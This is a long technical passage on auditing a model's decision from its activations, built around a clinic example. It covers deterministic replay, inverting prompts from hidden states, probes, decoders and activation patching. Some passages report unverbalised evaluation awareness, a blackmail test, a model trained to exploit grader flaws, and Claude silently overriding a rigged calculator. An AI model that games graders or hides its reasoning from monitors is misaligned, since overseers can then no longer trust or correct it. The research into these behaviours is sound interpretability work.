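Quantisation, which stores weights or activations in fewer bits to save memory, also changes the computation, so the replay has to use the same format as the original. The choice of software matters too. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching between two common programs for running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, caused differences about as large as storing attention's intermediate results in eight bits.

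The investigator may also replay the wrong text. When a long run approaches the model's length limit, the software may drop old messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose it shortened the medication list to "several heart drugs" before the model gave its advice. The model's input would then no longer have contained the word "warfarin", and replaying the full transcript would produce activations that never occurred in the original run. The log therefore has to preserve the exact text the model received at each pass.

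### How large are the differences?

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software always picking the most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With new routines that kept the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen-3-8B, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

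A faithful replay may still be possible despite the eighty answers, because a single changed token can change all the later text, and a replay prevents this by supplying the recorded tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) found that tokens rarely changed, and only where the top scores were nearly tied. Before the first change, the keys and values, which are the vectors that attention uses from earlier positions, did not measurably drift. Rechecking only the near-ties, 18.56% of generation steps for Llama-3.1-8B, was enough to produce the same text every time. *LLM-42* (2026) also found such changes rare. Its system recomputes a window of recent tokens before releasing them and goes back if the results differ. The *MarginGate* experiments did not cover mixture-of-experts models, where a different choice of experts could cause larger changes.

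Probabilities can also shift without changing any token, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends measuring them across repeated runs. The clinic's investigator could replay the disputed run 20 times with different batch sizes. If the probability of advising against ibuprofen stays between 0.93 and 0.94, and changing an activation lowers it to 0.20, rounding cannot explain the drop (illustrative figures). But if the two options were nearly tied, rounding may have helped decide the original advice, and the replay may favour the other option.

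### Can activations reveal the prompt?

Suppose instead that someone kept the activations but lost the text. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the map from prompts to hidden states is almost always injective, meaning that no two prompts produce the same final vector at the last position.

For two different prompts *s* and *s′*, let *r(s; θ)* be that vector in a model with weights *θ*, and let

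*h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²*.

The prompts collide when *h(θ)* = 0. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough that *h* is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by showing that some weights separate the prompts, such as those that make an attention head copy the first token that differs. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, preserves this property because its steps do not squash a region with volume into one with none. The proof assumes exact real numbers and smooth functions throughout the network, so severe rounding can still create collisions.

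The SipIt algorithm recovers the prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. After recovering "Current medication:", for example, it might try "aspirin" and "metformin" before finding that "warfarin" matches. A prompt of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* needs at most *T × V* trials, and SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose promising candidates.

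"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" looked for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same hidden state. It compared about 5 billion pairs of states from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model tested. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. The paper then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models, again finding no collisions. SipIt, the paper's algorithm for recovering prompts from hidden states, recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when trying tokens at random. It also recovered 10-token prompts from two larger models with weights compressed to four bits.

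These prompts were much shorter than a typical patient record. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models and found that the prompts that were hardest to tell apart became even less distinct as they got longer. There were no collisions at full precision or with eight-bit activations, but there were a few with four-bit activations. SipIt also needs the states at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. They nevertheless argue that anyone who stores hidden states should protect them like the prompts, so a clinic would need to protect saved activations as it does patient records.

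### Why injectivity does not show a check

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the last state encodes the full input. If so, it determines whether the record lists warfarin, but that doesn't show that the model checked. A photograph of the record also determines whether warfarin is listed, and taking one doesn't involve checking for it. The theorem applies even to a model with random weights, which cannot apply a rule about ibuprofen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output probabilities. Under the same assumptions, a model that advises everyone against ibuprofen would still give each record at least slightly different probabilities.

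To evaluate the condition, a model also has to treat records that say "warfarin" and records that say "Coumadin" alike in some respect. Injectivity guarantees only that different records produce different states. An investigator could recover the text with SipIt and then search it for "warfarin", but then the investigator would be doing the check. If that procedure counted as a readout, nearly every model would encode every fact in its input. The claim that a condition is encoded is therefore not very informative unless the readout is much simpler than this, like those in the next section.

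### From outputs to hidden states

*Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) examines whether someone who sees only the tokens can determine the hidden states that produced them. In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine its internal states. The paper proves that standard transformers are observable, but that a system prompt hidden from the user can make them unobservable, because different sequences of hidden states can then produce the same text.

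The patient may be in this position, because the hidden system prompt could contain the warfarin rule or could tell the model never to recommend ibuprofen to anyone, and she could not tell which from the conversation. An investigator therefore needs the system prompt. Even then, observability, like injectivity, only makes the states recoverable in principle and does not show whether they include a check.

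### How much can happen between two tokens?

The intermediate results a model writes down are part of the record, and opaque serial depth measures how much sequential computation can take place between them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each operation needs the result of the one before. An operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add both pairs in parallel and one to add the results. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

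For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they calculated upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest model in their comparison to 11,662 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, since a shorter chain might compute the same function. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an approximate formula for standard transformers, with a slightly different definition of a step:

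*depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in each vector, *n* is the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100,000 tokens, the 80-layer model from the start of this section has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of tokens adds only one step per layer.

Each of these steps is a single arithmetic operation, so thousands of them make up fewer steps of reasoning. They are still more than enough for a simple check, since the compiled network described earlier looks for warfarin with one attention head and one MLP block. A limit on depth therefore cannot show whether such a check took place between two tokens. The limit matters more for conditions that take many dependent steps to work out, such as a dose that depends on a long series of earlier adjustments. If those steps do not fit into one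 pass, the model has to write some of them down.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, even if later training makes the chain of thought illegible. By this measure, no open chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000, although models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text could go far higher. The depth of closed models is unknown. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in the paper, gave only a ratio, saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

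### Who can replay a closed model?

Anyone with enough hardware can replay an open model, because its developer has published the weights. In a small case study, Karvonen and colleagues checked companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B against a trusted copy of the model. Only the developer, or someone else with access to the weights, can replay a closed model. The clinic can save its own prompts and the answers it receives, but it may not have the developer's system prompt, the full chain of thought or the numerical settings. It has to rely on a company that may have an interest in the result, and that company must still have the model version that gave the advice.

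The developer could make its later replay easier to verify by providing fingerprints of the activations with each answer. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, the developer multiplies an activation vector *a* by a random matrix *P*, which reduces thousands of numbers to a short list, *f = Pa*. Similar activations have similar fingerprints, so an auditor can repeat the calculation after a replay and measure the distance between the two lists. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect that weights had been compressed to four bits. Fingerprints typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, so a 100,000-token run would need at most about 2 MB instead of 131 GB. The clinic could keep the fingerprints as evidence from the time of the advice, but an auditor with access to the weights would still have to compare them with a replay.

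## Reading the condition from the activations: probes and text decoders

A successful replay gives the clinic's investigator a very large set of unlabelled numbers, the model's activations. To show that they encode the condition, the investigator needs a readout, which is a stated procedure for getting the condition's value from the activations. A probe does this for one condition chosen in advance, such as whether the record lists warfarin. Text decoders turn activations into words without the investigator having to name a condition first.

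### Training a probe

The usual probe is a linear classifier. It takes an activation vector *h* and computes

*p = sigmoid(w·h + b)*, where *sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*.

The vector *w* has one weight for each number in *h*, and *w·h* is a weighted sum like the readouts in the earlier example of three facts in two numbers. The constant *b* shifts the total, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability. A total of 2, for instance, gives *p* = 0.88. For the clinic, the procedure has four steps:

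1. Write several hundred pairs of records that differ only in the condition. One record in each pair lists warfarin, and the other lists a different drug in the same place.
2. Run the model on every record and save the activations at the chosen layers and token positions.
3. Set *y* = 1 for records that list warfarin and *y* = 0 for the others. Then adjust *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which penalises confident mistakes most. The model's own weights stay fixed.
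4. Test the probe on new records that word the condition differently, for example "Coumadin" or "on warfarin since the valve operation".

The replacement drug should vary from pair to pair, or the probe could learn to recognise the replacement instead of warfarin. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) used matched inputs to study a model that acts on an image and an instruction. Each of its 256 scenes came with several instructions that referred to different objects. The model saw exactly the same image each time, so only the instruction could cause a difference in the activations. Most of each image was background, which had the same label whatever the instruction. A probe could label the background correctly without any information about the instruction, so it has to be scored only on the parts of the image whose label depends on the instruction.

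A good score means different things at different positions. Positions before the warfarin entry can't contain information about it, because attention never draws on later tokens. At the entry itself, the probe may only be detecting the word. A good score at the last position before the answer is more informative, because it means that information about the entry has reached the place where the advice begins.

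The best layer also varies. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that Bürger and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and that the middle layers worked best in small models such as Llama-3-8B. Investigators therefore usually try many combinations of layer and position. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a separate probe for every layer and every position after the instruction, picked one, and used the test data only once, on that probe. This precaution matters because some useless probes will do well by luck. If 400 useless probes were each tested on 100 records, they would get about 50% right on average, but the luckiest would get about 65%.

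The investigator should also confirm that the model can do the task. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measured each model's performance before studying how it represented instructions, because a model that cannot solve a task may not represent the instruction for it either. For example, a probe on the clinic's model may fail on "Coumadin" because the model never learned that Coumadin is warfarin.

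### What else could explain a good score?

Even if the probe is right on 96% of new records (an illustrative figure), its accuracy may have little to do with anything the model worked out. The activations are computed from the record, so a probe can succeed because the word "warfarin" is still recoverable from them. Four comparisons help show whether the probe is detecting more than the record's wording.

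The simplest baseline is a classifier that is given only the input. If a search for the word "warfarin" also gets 96%, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model did more than pass that word along. The probe and the word search should differ on records that say "Coumadin" or "stopped warfarin in 2019", where the word search gives the wrong answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* included such a baseline, which used only the number of words in each prompt.

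Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, show how much an input baseline can change the interpretation of a probe's accuracy. They gave models conflicting instructions, for instance a system prompt that asked for JSON, a data format, and a user who asked for plain prose. A linear probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which side Llama-3.1-8B would follow. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, was 97%. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had asked for what reached 80%, because some conflicts nearly always ended the same way. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points, not the 47 suggested by a comparison with guessing. Shuffling the labels at random reduced the probe's accuracy to about 50%, so the probe was not just fitting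 noise.

A second comparison uses a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. As the previous section explained, such a network still preserves its input almost perfectly, so a probe may read the warfarin entry from it too. If the probe scores 90% on the untrained network and 96% on the trained one, most of its accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

Control tasks test how much a probe can learn by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. The clinic's investigator could toss a coin to label each drug name, giving aspirin 1, metformin 0 and so on. A probe that gets 96% on the real condition and 60% on the random labels probably relies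 on structure already in the activations. One that gets 97% and 94% can memorise almost anything, so its 97% is weak evidence about the model (all these figures are illustrative). This is a reason to prefer linear probes to larger networks, which can work out an answer that the model never computed.

The last comparison tests whether the probe detects the condition or only a correlate of it, such as old age. Matched pairs keep the probe from learning age, because both records in a pair give the same age, but they do not remove correlates within the entry itself, such as a mention of blood tests. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives an example of this problem in its title. To check for it, the investigator can test the probe on records in which the correlate and the condition do not occur together, such as one for a woman of 78 who takes no blood thinner.

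### Will the model follow the instruction?

A few experiments have probed for something closer to a check than a word in a record is. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's response would comply with a simple instruction. They reported AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). With activations from the first token, the probes reached 0.74 to 0.88 across four models on new tasks with familiar types of instruction. On new types of instruction, they did little better than guessing, at 0.50 to 0.56.

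The clinic is therefore unlikely to learn from a probe trained on other rules whether its model followed the one about warfarin. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction their probes used was more closely related to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. The probes' good scores on familiar instructions may partly come from detecting prompts that the model tends to obey. This is useful for predicting compliance, but it is not evidence that the model compared its planned response with the instruction.

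### Does the model register that an answer is right?

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied chains of thought that arrive at several intermediate answers. They split each chain where words such as "wait" or "double-check" suggested a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract each answer and compare it with the correct one. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict whether each attempt's answer was correct, using the last layer's activation at the end of the attempt. Many of the best probes were linear.

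On new problems from the same dataset, AUROC was generally above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a set of competition problems. The scores were also well calibrated in most cases, so answers that a probe scored at 80% were right about 80% of the time. The probes transferred unevenly to other kinds of problem. One trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K problems and 0.80 on harder maths problems from the MATH dataset, but only 0.69 on AIME and 0.56 on logic puzzles.

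The activations carried information about whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished it. On MATH, the probe for one 8-billion-parameter model was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79% accurate at best. The early accuracy is hard to explain as a check of a finished answer. The probe may have detected how well the attempt was going, or how easy the problem was, since easy problems produce more right answers. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would separate these possibilities.

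The same work gives a reason to doubt that models use the information they encode. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe gave a high probability that an answer was correct, which cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. Without this intervention, the models kept reasoning after their activations already indicated that the answer was right. They may have used this information in other ways, but they did not use it efficiently to decide when to stop.

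### Reading every layer

A probe at one layer reads only that layer's activations. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the change from each layer to the next. In the notation of the first section, this is *r′ − r*, which is what the layer added to the residual stream. Much of *r* stays the same from layer to layer, including information about which word is at that position, and the subtraction removes it. For the warfarin record, this should reduce the effect of the word itself and make it easier to see what the model did with it.

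They gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a candidate answer, and trained a small recurrent network to predict whether the answer was correct. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, and this one took in the changes at every token and layer in order. They trained it on one set of science questions and tested it on eight other benchmarks, mainly of common sense and reading comprehension. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on those eight for two training sets.

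| What the classifier read | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Changes at the middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Changes at all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Changes at all layers and tokens, order ignored | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Changes at all layers and tokens, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |
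| Activations at all layers and tokens, in order | 83.6% | 76.6% |

Reading more layers clearly helped, but the advantage of changes over plain activations was less consistent. Plain activations did slightly better when the training set was ARC-Easy and clearly better when it was ARC-Challenge, while changes did better when it was OpenBookQA, with 76.8% against 69.9%. In a separate test, Damirchi and colleagues trained both classifiers to detect toxic text on one dataset and tested them on another whose toxicity is more implicit. For Llama-3.1-8B, changes gave 84.2%, activations 82.0% and the linear probe 79.6%.

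This classifier is more powerful than a linear probe because it has 4.76 million parameters and takes the whole computation as input, so it could combine pieces of information that the model itself never combined. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features it learns remain implicit. If the classifier separated records with warfarin from records without it, the clinic would know that the difference was somewhere in the computation, but not where or in what form.

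### From a probe score to one run

Suppose a probe gives a high score on the disputed run. The investigator can already see that the record lists warfarin, so the score adds no information about what the record contains. The investigator still doesn't know whether the model registered the entry, meaning that it carried the information forward to where the advice begins.

The probe's error rates must measure how well it detects whether the model registered warfarin. Testing it on records with and without warfarin shows only how well it tells the records apart, so the investigator also needs test runs in which the record lists warfarin but the model failed to register it. One way to find these runs is to ask the model after each record which drugs the patient takes, and count warfarin as registered if the answer includes it. This method is imperfect because the question prompts the model to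 look at the record again.

Suppose the probe gives a positive result in 95% of runs in which the model registered the entry, and in 5% of runs in which it did not. These figures are illustrative. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then

0.95 / 0.05 = 19,

which means that a positive result is 19 times as likely if the model registered the entry. To get the new odds, the investigator multiplies the odds before the test by 19. After a negative result, they multiply by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

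| Odds before the test | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 99.4% | 32% |
| 1 to 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 to 9 | 68% | 0.6% |

How much doubt a positive result leaves depends on how often the model registers entries like the disputed one. If the entry is in a short, tidy record and the model usually registers entries in such records, the investigator might start with odds of 9 to 1 that it registered this one, and a positive result is then strong evidence. If the entry is in the middle of a long record of a kind in which the model registers only one entry in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9, and after the same result there is still about one chance in three that the model missed it.

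The ratio of 19 is an estimate. If the 5% comes from five false positives in 100 test runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the final probability could then be as low as 49% or as high as 83%. The investigator also cannot multiply by 19 again for each further position where the probe gives a positive result, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the probe will often be wrong at several of them at once. These calculations also assume that the disputed run resembles the test runs. Heo and colleagues' results on new types of instruction show how far a probe's performance can fall when it does not.

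### Why a failed probe proves little

A negative probe result can lower the probability that the model registered the entry, but only if the probe normally detects registered entries. The probe may miss one because the investigator looked at the wrong layer or position, trained it on too few records, or tested a wording unlike any in the training set.

The information may also be in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose two numbers in an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the record lists warfarin, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it does not. The two numbers encode the condition perfectly, since their product is 1 if warfarin is listed and −1 if it is not. But no choice of *w* and *b* gets more than three of the four cases right. A small neural network could learn the multiplication, but it would have the extra power that control tasks are meant to detect.

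More generally, a failed probe shows only that one readout could not find the condition at one place. The last activation almost always determines the whole prompt, by the injectivity theorem from the previous section, so the entry is almost never strictly absent from it. To argue that the model missed the entry, the investigator should show that the same probe succeeds on similar records in which the model did register it, and should try other layers, positions and readouts.

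### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. In the disputed run, the model may have reacted to something that nobody at the clinic has thought of, such as the brand of knee brace in the record. The clinic could ask the model what it reacted to, but models may describe their own computation inaccurately.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations inside eight open models and asked each one whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. In two of the models, a linear probe on the same activations detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so the information was available and the others did not express it. The alterations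 were artificial, and the models had at most 15 billion parameters. The results are a reason to compare a model's report of a check with its activations, but they do not show that a model can never report a check correctly.

Vocabulary projection, often known as the logit lens, reads activations with a part that the model already has. A transformer's last step multiplies its final vector by a matrix *U*, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary and so produces a score for each. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer:

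*scores = U · norm(h)*,

where *norm* is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. At the position where the advice begins, for example, the highest scores halfway through the model might belong to "bleeding", "blood" and "clot". This would suggest that the model had registered the danger, although the investigator never named it. The method is cheap and requires no training, but it can only return single tokens. A relation such as "the patient's mother takes warfarin" has no token of its own. Information in an early layer may also be in a form that the model's last step cannot read, a problem that trained variants of the lens try to correct.

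Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers take an activation from a text they know some fact about, such as what the system prompt instructs, and train the oracle to answer a question about that fact. They could then ask the oracle, "Does the patient take a drug that affects bleeding?" An oracle is more flexible than a probe, but the wording of the question can suggest an answer.

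*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in oracles trained at Anthropic. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers. In a test about a request to bypass electronic locks, one attributed the model's answer to a brand name being meant to be memorable, which had nothing to do with the case. The training recipe was simple, and better training might reduce both problems.

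### Natural language autoencoders

The main subject of that paper is a decoder that nobody asks a question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z* about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction close to the original, by minimising the average of

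*‖h − AR(z)‖²*,

where *AR(z)* is the reconstructor's output. If the text omits something important, the reconstructor has to guess it and the error grows. This gives the verbalizer an incentive to include what the activation encodes, without anyone having to label it.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on short summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the system always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with the full method. They found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced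 the fraction only slightly.

They also tested whether the texts contained information known to be in the activations. Results on all five tests improved during training for all three Claude models examined, but some gains were small. In a classification test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that saw the full input would probably have done well on all five tests, so they compare stages of training but do not show that the decoder is the best tool for these tasks.

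A more demanding experiment looked for signs that a model recognised it was being tested, which it can do without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded activations from 50 random tokens in each transcript and had a grader look for references to a test in the decoded text. The grader found them in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the tests more realistic generally lowered the rate, which is consistent with the decoder detecting real suspicion.

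The decoder also missed cases where the model wrote about being tested, including in an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The 50 randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, and even the texts decoded from activations right next to the model's written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rates only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

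### When the decoder makes things up

The texts often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For instance, after a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and false claims usually had some connection to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

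The decoder is less reliable on details than on themes, which is a serious weakness for the clinic. It may well get a theme right, such as "an older patient with a risk of bleeding", but the rule depends on a detail, "the patient takes warfarin". The investigator can compare that claim with the record, but a match would confirm only that the claim is true, not that the activation encoded the drug's name. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can draw inferences that a linear probe cannot, and it might have inferred warfarin from other information in the activation, such as a blood test and a heart valve.

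The choice of layer also matters here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system. A decoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced texts that referred to those flaws. Texts from a decoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not identify them as known flaws, but did include some of the resulting habits.

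These decoders are also slow. They generate about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so decoding every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hypotheses and testing those by other means. In one of their cases, which resembles a failed check, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The decoded texts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the calculator. A separate method, which traces the influence of internal features, supported this account. A later section describes how investigators used such decoders on real incidents.

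### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Readouts matter even more for latent reasoning models, which do not write out their intermediate steps. Before answering, such a model repeatedly feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models and allowed six hidden steps.

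Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed these steps. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers when forced to answer without them, so a trace read from the steps would have explained little. The steps did matter on arithmetic word problems, and the researchers used vocabulary projection to look for the calculation there.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected calculation is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In one model, 30 and 40 appeared as the top number at two of the hidden steps, and 70 at the last. When the search could also take numbers from the question, it found a complete correct calculation in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, but in only 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones.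 A control search looked for calculations from five other problems of the same length, and even the best match appeared only 2% to 8% of the time.

The 65% to 93% range depends heavily on the numbers taken from the question. Without them, the figure was 65% for the best model and 8% to 17% for the other three, which mostly encoded the results of steps but not their inputs.

This search works only if the investigator already knows the right calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that needs no known answer:

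1. Take the top number at a hidden step and list the calculations that could have produced it.
2. Change one of the numbers in the question that a listed calculation depends on, and run the model again. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, for example, a step that encodes 10 × 3 = 30 should now show 60.
3. Repeat this with three different changes, and keep the calculation if enough of the predictions come true.
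4. Work backwards from the answer and join the verified steps into a complete calculation.

For the best model, this produced a verified calculation for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three predictions had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. It succeeded far less often when the answer was wrong. The larger Coconut model had rates up to 49 percentage points lower than the smaller one. All these models learned from written calculations during training, which may have made their hidden steps unusually easy to read.

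The investigator in the clinic example could also use the second step. If a decoder's text mentions warfarin, the investigator can replace warfarin with a vitamin in the record and decode again. If the new text still mentions warfarin, the mention probably came from something other than the entry. If the mention disappears, the decoder's text depends on the entry, but the investigator still doesn't know whether the advice depends on it.

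Training a decoder to write explanations makes it harder to judge whether its output comes from the activations. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that reasons in hidden vectors and a second model that explains the filter's decisions on request. A language model judged up to 87.73% of the explanations acceptable. But the second model receives the conversation as well as the hidden vectors, so it could write a plausible explanation from the conversation alone. Adding the vectors improved the explanations, which suggests that the second model used them to some extent. Even so, an acceptable explanation can differ from the reason for the filter's decision.

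### Information the model may not use

All these methods show only what the activations encode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither of their methods proves that a model uses the calculations it encodes. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found that latent reasoning models can become more accurate during training while responding less to edits that change the correct answer. The next section describes an experiment in which a model's activations encoded digits that the model did not use.

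A very accurate probe may find a direction that has little influence on the output. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to separate cases in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from those in which it followed the user. All three worked, but they found very different directions. On four selected conflicts, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses. Pushing its activations along the direction that best separated the cases raised that rate only to 15.6%, while pushing them along the average direction of four other probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

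A probe can detect a condition perfectly even when changing the activation along the probe's direction would not test the effect of that condition alone. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *s + n* and *n*, where *s* is 1 if the record lists warfarin and 0 if not, and *n* is how urgent the complaint sounds. If *n* varies widely, the first number alone doesn't reliably show whether the record lists warfarin. Subtracting the second from the first gives *s* exactly, so the best probe has *w* = (1, −1). But pushing the activation along that direction also lowers the second number, and the model may then treat the complaint as less urgent.

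## Testing whether the condition affected the decision: activation patching and causal tracing

To find out whether the advice depends on the encoded warfarin entry, the investigator has to change the activations and see whether the advice changes. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. It inserts only values that the model computed, unlike shifting an activation along a probe's direction.

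### Three runs and one number

For the clinic, the procedure needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the investigator replays the disputed record and saves the activations.
2. In the changed run, the record lists a vitamin instead of warfarin. The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that all later tokens keep their positions.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the changed record again, but the investigator overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

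The result is easiest to measure at the token where the two possible answers first differ. Let *m* be the model's score for "avoid" minus its score for "take", before it converts scores into probabilities. This is called the logit difference. Restoration is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

*R = (m_patched − m_changed) / (m_clean − m_changed)*

Suppose *m* is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the changed run and 1.5 in the patched run (illustrative figures). Then

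*R* = (1.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.7.

The model favours "avoid" by about 20 to 1 in the clean run, "take" by about 7 to 1 in the changed run, and "avoid" by about 4.5 to 1 in the patched run. So restoring this one activation is enough to reverse the advice. With these figures, the advice reverses once *R* passes 0.4, where *m* is zero. *R* is negative if restoring the activation moves the model further from the clean answer.

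A high *R* means little when the patch restores the input or the output. Restoring the vector at the word "warfarin" before the first layer puts the word back, and restoring the vector at the last position after the last layer copies the clean answer. A high *R* is informative at the layers and positions in between, where it shows that information from the entry has arrived and that later layers respond to it.

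*R* is also unreliable when *m* hardly differs between the first two runs. If the nurse's note alone is enough to produce the advice, *m* might be 3.0 with warfarin and 2.8 without it. A patch that raises *m* from 2.8 to 2.9 then gives an *R* of 0.5, although it has almost no effect on the advice. The investigator should therefore report all three values of *m*.

### Restoring and removing

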